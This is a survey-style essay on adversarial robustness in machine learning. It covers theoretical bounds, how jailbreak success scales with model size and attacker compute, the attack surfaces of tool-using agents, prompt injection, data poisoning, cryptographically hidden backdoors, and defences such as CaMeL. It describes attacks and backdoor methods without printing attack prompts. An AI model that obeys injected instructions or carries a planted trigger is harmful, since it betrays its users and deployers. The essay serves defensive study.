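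Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke also tried a smaller "effective" dimension. For MNIST they assumed 15 to 150 dimensions, which implies that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust networks had needed between 200,000 and three million. For ImageNet they estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks trained to be robust on it at the time had at most about a billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

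The factor d comes from an assumption called isoperimetry, which roughly requires the data to be spread out enough for smooth functions to be nearly constant. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and gets a bound of only √(n/p). On MNIST, 60,000 parameters would then allow an L of about 1. The case for very large models therefore depends on how real images are distributed. Engineers may also be able to avoid the bound by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise.

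### Clues that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial inputs exploit real patterns in the data, which they called *non-robust features*. These patterns help to predict the right label, but people don't notice them and small changes can reverse them. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" just as well.

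In one experiment, researchers made small changes to images until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. To a person, the new training set looked full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. Yet the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It must have learned from the small changes, so they contained real information about the classes. This would explain why images altered to fool one network can also fool another, since networks trained for the same task would pick up many of the same faint patterns.

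The experiment shows that such features exist, but not that they account for every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are, arguing that useful ones should also help networks that learn in other ways. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

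If this view is right, testing on more images of the same kind won't expose the problem, because the fragile patterns predict the right label in the test images too.

### What the inevitability theorems assume

Several of these results have led people to say that adversarial inputs are inevitable. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, sorts the theorems by what they assume about the classifier, the data and the attack. Besides the work already described, it covers a theorem by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri on networks with random weights and one by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić on networks of a fixed size. It also covers *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), whose theorem applies to any classifier.

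| Proved by | Classifier | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Linear | Any | Small changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the score |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Any with a given error rate | Two concentric spheres | The average distance to an error shrinks as 1/√n |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Any | Not too concentrated | Most points are misclassified or close to another label |
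| Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri | ReLU network with random weights | Any single input | In high dimensions, a small change very probably alters the output |
| Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić | Networks of one fixed size | A specially constructed set | Every accurate network is unstable, though a larger one can be accurate and stable |

No theorem in the table covers a trained network of any size on real photos. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images, but again with random weights. The theorems of Gilmer and of Shafahi also prove only that a nearby error exists, without giving a way to find it, but in practice attackers usually find one by following the network's gradients.

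The most serious objection is that real images don't fill the space evenly. Shafahi and colleagues treat an image as a point in a cube, with every colour value between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class compared with an even spread over the cube. If the classifier assigns that class no more than half of the cube, the share of its images that are misclassified or within a distance ε of another label is at least

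1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and the share is 99.97 per cent when ε = 1. In an image with 150,528 colour values, a change of that size alters each value by less than one step in 255. If the class instead occupies only half the range of each colour value, U is 2^150,528, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129. A change that large alters every value by a third of its full range, which anyone would notice.

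Work by Shafahi and colleagues similarly suggests that the variety of the images matters more than the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no variety, and proved that this does not change the best achievable robustness relative to the size of the image. CIFAR-10 photos have about as many dimensions as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but classifiers trained on the photos were far easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the way of measuring a change.

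There is also direct evidence that real networks are less robust than geometry allows. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 per cent of MNIST images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. For an ordinary network with a 0.7 per cent error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. Geometry would therefore allow digit classifiers to be about five times as robust at a similar error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly calls the sphere theorem "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

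Bastounis and colleagues argue that regulations on AI reliability must take account of theorems showing that some failures are inevitable. This is a reasonable warning against demanding perfect resistance to every change, but the theorems don't quantify how much resistance a real system could achieve.

A theorem about every possible classifier also applies to a person sorting photos, but people still give the altered photos their original labels. Either natural photos don't meet the theorem's assumptions, or people's error rate is low enough that the theorem doesn't rule out their resistance to changes this small.

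Part of the answer is that some theorems count a change of label as a failure even when the correct label has changed too. In one example from Bastounis and colleagues, the correct class of a point on a sphere depends on which side of the equator it lies. Almost every point is close to the equator, so a small move can take it across, and a classifier that then changes its answer is correct. The task itself is sensitive to small changes. The altered photos are different, because slightly changing the pixels in a photo of a panda does not change the correct label.

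Ford and colleagues' explanation is easier to reconcile with human vision. They cite evidence that networks were much worse than people at recognising noisy images. If people make fewer errors in noise, then under the same geometry, the nearest image they would misclassify can be farther away. Comparing people with networks isn't quite fair, since researchers designed these attacks against networks and can't calculate a brain's gradients. People might do worse against changes designed for them. But they resist the changes that defeat networks, so the geometry of photos doesn't force every classifier to be fooled by those particular changes.

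## Are larger models harder to attack?

Bubeck and Sellke's bound allows larger models to be more robust, but only experiments can show whether they are. Most experiments report an attack success rate, which depends on the attacker as much as on the model.

### What one success rate leaves out

Suppose an attack on a chatbot works on 1 per cent of tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. With 300 tries it is 95 per cent. In general, if each try works with probability p, an attacker needs about 3/p tries for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If the developer cuts the success rate to 0.1 per cent, the attacker needs about 3,000 tries, which take 50 minutes at one a second.

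The tries may not be independent. If an attack always works on one harmful request in 100 and never on the others, its average success rate is also 1 per cent, but repeating it does not help with the other 99. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the 63 per cent expected from independent tries.

A defence can look much less effective when the attacker searches more extensively. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked retrievers, the models that find relevant passages for a search query. An attack succeeded if an edited version of an irrelevant passage came first in the results. With a modest search for edits, attacks succeeded 72 per cent of the time against an ordinary retriever and 9 per cent against one trained to resist them. With a search that could try 16 times as many edited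 texts, the figures were 99.7 and 78 per cent. These results suggest that the training stopped seven in eight otherwise successful attacks when the search was modest, but only about one in five when it was larger.

The result also depends on how success is judged. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 harmful requests to each of seven openly available language models. A judging model rated 29.1 per cent of the replies at least partly harmful, but only 2.6 per cent fully harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate was 18.4 per cent according to the judging model, but 40.8 per cent according to a simpler check for standard refusal phrases. The check recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks.

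### The same attacks on many sizes of model

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same collection of text, so differences in training data can't explain differences between sizes. Howe's team turned each model into a classifier for six tasks, and counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the input correctly before the attack.

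The effect of model size varied by task. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. In spam detection, the attack worked better on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million. In comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Results for Qwen2.5, a newer model family, were also mixed.

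The trend was clearer for chat models that have to refuse harmful requests, where each larger Qwen2.5 model was harder to attack than the one before. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had received safety training, while the classifiers had not. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites an older result that fits this explanation. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as size increased from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training showed no trend.

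### When both sides spend more

Attackers can also use more computation. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, attack success rose smoothly with the amount of computation attackers used, whether or not the model had been defended with *adversarial training*, which means training a model on inputs that attackers have altered. Larger models needed fewer altered inputs to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each input took more computation to process.

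Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate against the computation the defender has used for training. On logarithmic scales the slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only ten times as much.

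However, with the same amount of defensive training, larger models take more compute to attack. If this trend continues, a large enough model could take more compute to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation, and the two amounts are not quite comparable, because the defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to attack each input separately. A real attacker might find one change that works on many inputs, or copy someone else's attack.

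In a preregistered analysis, Canale estimated that the computing needed to bring attack success below 10 per cent grew as N^0.60, where N is the model's size, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much computing for defence. Its original training would take about ten times as much, so defence would become a smaller share of the total.

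This only weakly supports the hopeful view. The analysis used public data on Pythia classifiers, apparently from Howe and colleagues' experiments, so it is not independent evidence. It also holds the attacker's target fixed instead of letting attackers grow stronger along with the models. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Canale makes no claim about today's leading models.

Canale also proves that estimates from small models can be too optimistic when the effort needed for defence is a sum of parts that grow at different rates. Suppose this effort is 100 × N^0.5 + N^1.5, where N is the model's size relative to the smallest model. Near N = 1 the first part dominates, and the effort seems to grow as N^0.5. At N = 100 the two parts are equal and the measured exponent is 1, and by N = 10,000 it is almost 1.5. The largest models Howe and colleagues attacked had 14 billion parameters,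 about a seventieth as many as Kimi K2, so their experiments could easily have missed a fast-growing part.

### The price of a successful attack

Security engineers have long rated systems by their *work factor*, the computing effort needed to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. If one model complies with a harmful request immediately and another only on the tenth try, the attack success rate after ten tries is 100 per cent for both, although the second took ten times the effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count the arithmetic operations an attack uses and measure how success rises with that total.

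The experiment covered three attacks on three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 200 harmful requests and up to ten steps for each. The gradient attack needs access to the model's parameters. The rewriting attack uses a second language model to rephrase the request, and the template attack uses ready-made wording. The table gives the average computation needed per request to reach a 50 per cent success rate, in trillions of operations, followed by the success rate after ten steps.

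| Parameters | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

From the smallest model to the largest, the average success gained per operation fell by a factor of 19.7 for the gradient attack but only 2.6 for the template attack. The template attack took the least computation at every size, so an attacker who can choose it needs only 2.8 times as much computation to reach 50 per cent success on the largest model as on the smallest. Testing the gradient attack alone would make size look like a much stronger defence than it is.

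Some of the increase in the attacker's computing would have occurred even if the larger model resisted no better. The gradient attack uses most of its computing to run the model under attack, and the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. Howe and colleagues remove most of this effect by expressing the attacker's computing as a share of the computing used to train the model, since both grow with the number of parameters. Measured that way, larger models were often only marginally harder to attack. The attacker still needs the extra computing to run a larger model, which this measure mostly leaves out.

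An attacker can sometimes avoid the computing needed to attack a large model directly by preparing the attack on a smaller one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared an attack on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used it on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it succeeded on 15 per cent of requests. The success rate soon stopped rising with more computing.

Counting operations also leaves out human work. The template attack seems to take little effort partly because other people had already written the templates. With a new safeguard, most of the effort may be the hours a skilled person spends looking for a way around it, and these studies don't measure that time.

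### Why the studies disagree

The clearest trend with model size comes from vision. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. On average, attack success fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models usually have more training data too, but after allowing for that, the fall was still 12.5 points. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the fitted line reaches zero attack success at about 35 billion parameters.

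These "attacks" were fixed changes, such as altered colours, patterned masks laid over the picture, and drawings in place of photos. Nobody searched for the change that would do the most damage to a particular model. The study is therefore better evidence of how models cope with unusual images than of how they withstand an opponent. Zimmerli and colleagues say somebody should check whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

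Larger reward models are not consistently harder or easier to attack. Reward models score other models' replies, and developers use the scores in training. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes from one series by editing bad replies until they scored higher than good ones. Crude edits, such as misspellings and repeated words, succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the model with 1 billion parameters, 57 per cent against the 3-billion model and 84 per cent against the 8-billion model. The middle model was also the hardest to fool with two other kinds of edit. In a separate test, inserting an irrelevant sentence into a good reply raised its score in 0.5 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 2 per cent for the largest. Something other than size could explain these differences, because there were only three sizes and each was built on a different Llama model.

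Niloy and Rahaman found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven models, so the larger models tended to be harder to attack. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but with only seven models, the correlation would have to be about −0.79 or stronger to reach significance. The study is therefore too small to show whether size helps. It also used one of the seven models, Phi-4, as the judge. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated Phi-4's ratings against people's, and in a preliminary check a non-expert found much lower rates of harm than Phi-4 did.

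Two of the seven models are labelled as having 7 billion parameters, but attacks succeeded 62 per cent of the time against the one from Mistral and 29 per cent against the one from Qwen. Differences in training probably explain much of that gap. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared four training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The template attack succeeded every time before the model learned to follow instructions, and 50 per cent of the time after it trained on example answers. Success rose to 67 per cent after training on preferences between answers, then to 90 per cent after training with automatically checked rewards. These changes are far larger than the difference between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion Qwen2.5 models under the same attack.

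Safety training can protect a model against one attack while making it more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested a Qwen3 model before and after extra safety training. The rewriting attack's success rate fell from 98 to 75 per cent, but the gradient attack's rose from 36 to 67 per cent. They suggest that the training used harmful requests in ordinary language, which look nothing like the text the gradient attack produces.

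### Attackers who study the defence

Old attacks are an easy test for a new safeguard, because a real attacker can study the safeguard first. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 recently published defences with attacks designed to counter each one. The defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

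Experiments on training show that a model's resistance to old attacks is a poor guide to its resistance to new ones. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model to resist crude edits, and the success rate of those edits fell from 93 to 67 per cent. But the success rate of replacing words with others that fitted the context fell only from 99 to 96 per cent. In the vision study, Zimmerli and colleagues trained a model on images with patterned masks. It learned to cope with masks of other shapes, but not with masks in new colours.

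A developer may not know what kind of attack to train against. Canale planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, so that a secret trigger would make them misbehave. Further training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger was enough to remove the backdoor. Ordinary safety training without the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

Tests with adaptive attackers are much better, but they give stronger evidence that a defence is weak than that it is strong. One success proves that the defence can be beaten. If ten specialists fail for a month, that shows only that those ten people failed with the time and tools they had. The 3/p formula can't turn their failures into a general bound, because attackers don't draw their methods at random from a fixed distribution, and one new idea could succeed where thousands of earlier tries failed.

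### Higher costs or a short delay?

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than impossible. If each try costs c and succeeds with probability q, an attacker expects to spend c/q per success. Cutting q from 10 per cent to 1 per cent makes each success ten times as expensive. That may deter a spammer who earns a fraction of a penny per message, but someone who badly wants one dangerous answer may still pay.

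A determined attacker's chance of success depends on whether anyone stops him from trying again. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 1 per cent, and each failed try has a 5 per cent chance of getting his account closed. In the pessimistic case, where he has unlimited tries, he would almost certainly succeed. With one account, his chance of succeeding before he loses it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 per cent. With six accounts it rises to 67 per cent, so the protection also depends on how hard it is to open a new one.

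Attackers need less effort on average when they share methods. If a specialist spends 40 hours finding a way past a safeguard and 1,000 people then copy it in a minute each, the average effort is under four minutes. The developer can respond by blocking the method. If attackers take a week to find each new method and the developer takes a day to block it, the safeguard can be bypassed one day in eight. If attackers learn to find a new method in a day, it can be bypassed half the time. Delaying attackers is therefore more useful when the developer notices and blocks successful attacks quickly.

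Neither closing accounts nor fixing gaps works well once anyone can download the model, because attackers can make unlimited attempts in private and the developer can't repair copies that people already have. Most of the experiments described here attacked downloadable models, with no one watching for repeated attempts. They may overstate how easily the same attacks would succeed against a well-monitored service, although few of them tested attacks adapted to the defence.

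## How does the attack surface grow when a model is connected to data and tools?

Giving a chatbot access to email enlarges its attack surface, and giving it tools such as a payment system increases the damage an attacker can do through it. Security engineers have measured this kind of exposure in ordinary software since the early 2000s.

### Counting the ways in

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) assessed the security of Windows by counting the features that attackers tend to use, such as open network connections, running services, user accounts and files that anyone may change. This was meant to improve on the two measures in common use. Counts of known bugs miss the ones nobody has found, and counts of security bulletins ignore how a particular computer is set up.

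The attack surface was the sum of the features' weights. An open network socket counted as 1. A named pipe, a channel that outsiders usually can't reach over the internet, counted as 0.8. A service counted as 0.4, plus 0.8 if it started by default and 0.9 if it ran with an administrator's powers.

Windows NT 4.0 with its web server had an attack surface score of 598.3, which fell to 395.4 after an administrator worked through a security checklist. On Windows 2000, the checklist reduced the score from 342.2 to 305.1. These numbers matched experience, since the Code Red worm of 2001 did not affect systems locked down in this way. Windows 2000 came with the web server switched on, and many of the worm's victims did not know they were running it.

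Howard and colleagues warned against relying on the total score because it adds different units, such as sockets and user accounts. A system with many open sockets can get the same score as one with many badly protected files. They recommended comparing versions of the same system, one kind of feature at a time, and thought comparing Windows with Linux would be a big mistake.

A later version of the measure counts the points where data enters or leaves a program, the channels that lead to them, and the stored data that outsiders can alter. It weights each by the damage an attacker could do through it, divided by the effort of getting access. Suppose an attacker could do five times as much damage through a function that runs with full administrator powers as through one with a guest's powers. The administrator function counts as 5 if anyone can call it, but only as 1 if callers need a password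 that takes five times the effort to get.

Attack surface counts the ways into a system, whether or not there is a fault behind them. A single fault can also be reached in several ways. In 2002 Microsoft reported that the Windows component for displaying web pages didn't check the length of certain embedded objects. The browser and the mail program both used this component, so an attacker could exploit the fault through a web page or an email. Blocking only one route left the other open until the component was repaired.

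### Does more code mean more security faults?

A larger program might have more faults behind each entry point. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) tested whether 28 simple measurements could identify the vulnerable files in the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel, each with over two million lines of code. The measurements covered how complex the code was, how often it had changed, and who had worked on it. In both projects, 24 of them differed between vulnerable files and the rest in the expected direction.

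Models that combined the three types of measurement found over 80 per cent of the known vulnerable files and wrongly flagged less than 25 per cent of the others. But under 1.4 per cent of the files were vulnerable, so more than 95 per cent of the warnings could be false. Among 10,000 files, such a model would flag about 110 of the 140 vulnerable ones and up to 2,500 harmless ones.

Complexity alone was a worse guide to vulnerabilities than the history of changes and of who made them. In Firefox, models based on complexity flagged 22 to 34 per cent of the files, but these contained 74 to 85 per cent of the code. Inspecting them instead of randomly chosen files reduced the number of lines an inspector had to read to find the same number of vulnerabilities by at most 7 per cent. So the complex files had more vulnerabilities mainly because they were longer, and their rate per line was about the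 same. However, Shin and colleagues could count only vulnerabilities that somebody had found, and people may search some files harder than others.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) compared how well language models and 23 simple code measurements, such as the number of loops, find vulnerable functions. The test used about 220,000 functions from open-source projects and the F1 score, which combines the share of vulnerable functions found with the share of warnings that are right. Together, the measurements scored 20.3 out of 100, the best language model 20.7, and random guessing 4.4. One measurement alone achieved over 90 per cent of the best model's score. Size and complexity therefore locate vulnerable functions much better than guessing, but still poorly.

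The comparison is weak evidence about today's language models, because the newest model Weissberg and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, and it judged each function in isolation. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) describes current models as very effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and thinks this favours attackers for now.

### Finding one fault or finding them all

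An attacker needs to find only one fault, while a defender has to find every fault an attacker might. Ross Anderson illustrated this with invented numbers in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In his example, a large product has a million faults, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. The attacker can test for 1,000 hours a year and the defender for 10 million.

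Together the faults appear about once every 1,000 hours, so in a year the attacker finds one and the defender finds about 10,000. But 10,000 is only 1 per cent of the total, which leaves a 99 per cent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's fault. (Anderson gave 100,000 faults and 10 per cent, which are ten times too high on his own assumptions. The correction makes his point stronger.)

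Anderson's assumption that all faults are equally hard to find understates the defender's chances. In Adams's IBM data, a few faults caused a large share of the failures. Suppose 100 easy faults account for half of all discoveries in Anderson's example. The defender will come across each of them about 50 times a year and so will know them all. The attacker's first find is as likely to be an easy fault as a hard one, so the chance that the defender already knows it rises from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

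AI tools can increase the amount of searching on both sides. If Anderson's defender keeps the same 10,000-fold lead and all faults are again equally hard to find, the results for one year are:

| Searching by both sides | Faults the attacker finds | Of these, unknown to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson's figures | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | 0.05 |

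More searching helps the attacker at first. With 1,000 times as much searching, the defender finds all but about 45 of the million faults, and the attacker probably has nothing left to use. This assumes that developers repair every fault as soon as they find it, users install the repairs at once, and no repair adds a new fault. It also assumes that faults can be repaired one at a time, which is often untrue of a learned model.

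### An office agent

An office agent might read incoming email and web pages, and be able to send email, pay invoices and delete files. An outsider can put text in either source, and that text might lead the agent to take any of the three actions, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 possible paths from an outsider to an action.

The agent is useful, so the company connects it to attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and customer chats, and gives it seven more actions. It now has six sources and ten actions, which make 60 possible paths from a source to an action. Connections have roughly tripled, from 5 to 16, while paths have grown tenfold, from 6 to 60.

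Some paths matter far more than others. One path runs from an incoming email, which anyone who knows the address can send, to a fraudulent payment, which the company may never recover. If the damage is 10 and the effort 1, that path counts as 10, the damage divided by the effort. A path from a document that only staff can edit to an unwanted calendar entry might have a damage of 1 and an effort of 5, and so count as 0.2, one-fiftieth as much. As with Windows, these weights are judgements, most useful for comparing two versions of the same agent.

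The count of 60 also leaves out indirect paths. If the agent can save notes and read them later, text from a web page may end up in its notes and influence a payment the following week, even if the page has been blocked by then.

If each path independently had a 1 per cent chance of being open to attack, at least one would be open in 6 per cent of agents with six paths and 45 per cent of agents with 60. But the paths are not independent, because the same model handles them all, much as the same Windows component handled both web pages and email. Wording that misleads the model in an email will often mislead it in a calendar invitation too. The chance that some path is open may be lower than 45 per cent, but an attacker who finds one open path will probably find others.

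### Why a model follows instructions in what it reads

Ordinary programs can keep instructions separate from data. If an employee enters "double my salary" as his middle name, the payroll program prints those words on his payslip and pays him the usual amount.

A language model receives its user's instructions and the document it is working on as a single stream of text. Developers put markers between the two, but Rescorla explains that these don't reliably stop the model from confusing them. The model has learned from examples to treat the marked text differently, but nothing forces it to do so every time. Placing instructions in material that a model will read is called *prompt injection*. The user is usually the victim and may never see these instructions, unlike in attacks through the user's own request, where the user is the attacker.

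Rescorla cites 18 papers posted online in 2025 that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as a request for a positive review. Nobody knows whether the instructions worked. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on office software and web browsers with built-in agents, in which injected text could make the agent do something harmful with the user's email or calendar.

The separation is also difficult in principle. If a user says "do whatever the landlord's email asks", the requests in the email are instructions. The agent then has to work out whether the landlord sent the email and which of the requests the landlord is entitled to make.

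Andy Zou and colleagues reported in 2025 on a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. Competitors made 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 (about 3.3 per cent) succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would need about 90 independent attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. In a benchmark made from the competition's attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much more robust. The 3.3 per cent doesn't show how often an ordinary office would suffer an attack, because the attempts came from people competing to succeed and included attacks through the user's own request as well as prompt injections.

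In November 2025 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test with strong prompt injections. The attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100. Some scenarios therefore seem to resist repeated attacks, but an attacker with 100 attempts still succeeded in most scenarios. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and it has since released newer models.

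Rescorla concluded in July 2026 that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection robustly, and that doing so may not be possible with current kinds of language model.

### Poisoned training data

Outsiders can also influence a model before it is finished through *data poisoning*, which means publishing text that the developer will collect for training. Large models need enormous and varied collections of text, much of it from strangers, some of whom lie about who they are.

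Statistical theory shows that there is a limit to how well any training method can cope with fake data. Suppose a website wants to know what share of a restaurant's real customers liked it. It has 450 good ratings and 550 bad ones, and up to 100 of the 1,000 may be fake. If there are 100 fakes and all are good ratings, 350 of 900 real customers liked the restaurant, or 39 per cent. If all 100 are bad ratings, 450 of 900 liked it, or 50 per cent. The website can't tell from the ratings which is true, and a million ratings in the same proportions would leave the same gap. The problem is worst when real customers disagree, because fakes are easier to spot among customers who nearly always agree.

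The limit depends on the share of the data that is fake, and an attacker has to write more text to make up the same share of a larger training set. But in an experiment published in October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that one kind of attack did not need more documents as the training set grew. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones, and added documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had over 20 times as much training text as the smallest. Those documents made up around 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's text. With 100 documents the attack did not work reliably.

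The two results are consistent because they concern different kinds of harm. Such a small share of fake ratings could hardly change a restaurant's average. A backdoor leaves the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but alters its response to a phrase that ordinary users never type. A test that draws its inputs from the operational profile would therefore almost certainly miss it.

Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not know whether the pattern would hold for much larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. They also put the documents into the training data themselves, while a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters. That may not be very hard, since work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, cited by Rescorla, shows that people can poison data on the live web cheaply. A planted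 backdoor might disappear during later training, though most of Canale's survived ordinary safety training.

### Models that someone else trained

Most companies that use AI get their models from a supplier, and many suppliers build on the same few models. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, warn that attacks can spread between systems that share software libraries or pretrained models. They mention a study of Android apps whose models had similar structures, in which attacks succeeded on all ten apps chosen as examples.

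A model's supplier may also be the attacker. A customer who downloads a model can't tell from its billions of parameters whether somebody designed it to misbehave. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that testing it may not help either. One of their methods for planting a backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

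Suppose a dishonest supplier sells a bank a model that approves or rejects loan applications. A hidden part of the model checks unimportant details of each application, such as the pennies in each amount, for a valid digital signature and reverses the decision if it finds one. The supplier can add a signature to the application of anyone who pays him, but the bank's testers would have to forge one to trigger the reversal. If a random application has a one in 2^128 chance of containing a valid signature, random testing would take an average of 2^128 applications to find one, which is far too many to try.

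The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a reasonable time, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The proof also assumes that the bank only runs the model, since an expert who examined its structure might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second method that hides the backdoor even from someone who can see all the parameters and the training data. They proved this only for certain simple models, not for large language models, and the proof relies on further unproved assumptions about which problems are hard for computers.

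A buyer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. If the bank rounded every amount to the nearest pound before giving it to the model, the rounding would erase any signature hidden in the pennies. But the bank has to guess where a signature might be, and a supplier who expects the rounding can hide the signature somewhere else.

### Limiting what an attack can do

Nobody can guarantee how a model will respond to hostile text, so current best practice, as Rescorla describes it, is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. These limits also help when a model makes a mistake without any attacker.

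The simplest way to reduce the number of paths is to remove permissions and sources, as administrators did with the Windows checklist. Going back from ten actions to five would halve the office agent's 60 paths, and also going back from six sources to two would leave ten. The company could instead divide the work among three agents, each with two of the sources. With three actions for two of the agents and four for the third, there would be 6 + 6 + 8 = 20 paths. This works only if the agents can't pass text to each other. The agent that reads invoices in the email could then no longer send them to the agent that pays them, so an employee would have to pass them on.

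A rule that Meta published in October 2025 is easier to apply than a count of paths. Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should be able to do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that reads strangers' emails and the company's private files would need a person's approval before it sent anything. Approval takes time, and someone who approves 200 harmless messages a day may stop reading them.

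In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a more flexible design called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and can return only pieces of information, such as an amount or a date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks actions that break written rules.

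If the user asks the system to pay an invoice, the first model plans to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. Hidden text in the email can't add a step that deletes files, because the plan was complete before any model read the email. The text could still supply a false account number, so the company needs a rule that payments go only to accounts on its list of suppliers. As with the checks that Koomullil tested, the protection depends on the quality of the written rules.

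On a standard set of office and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. The loss on these tasks is small, but Rescorla calls defences of this type a partial solution at best. They can block harmful actions but can't stop hidden text from turning a bad review into a good one, because the review is just information that the second model returns. The design suits tasks whose steps the first model can plan in advance. An agent told to follow the instructions in the landlord's email can't plan until it has read the email, so it would have to refuse or ask the user to approve each step.

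## How often do deployed systems harm people outside them?

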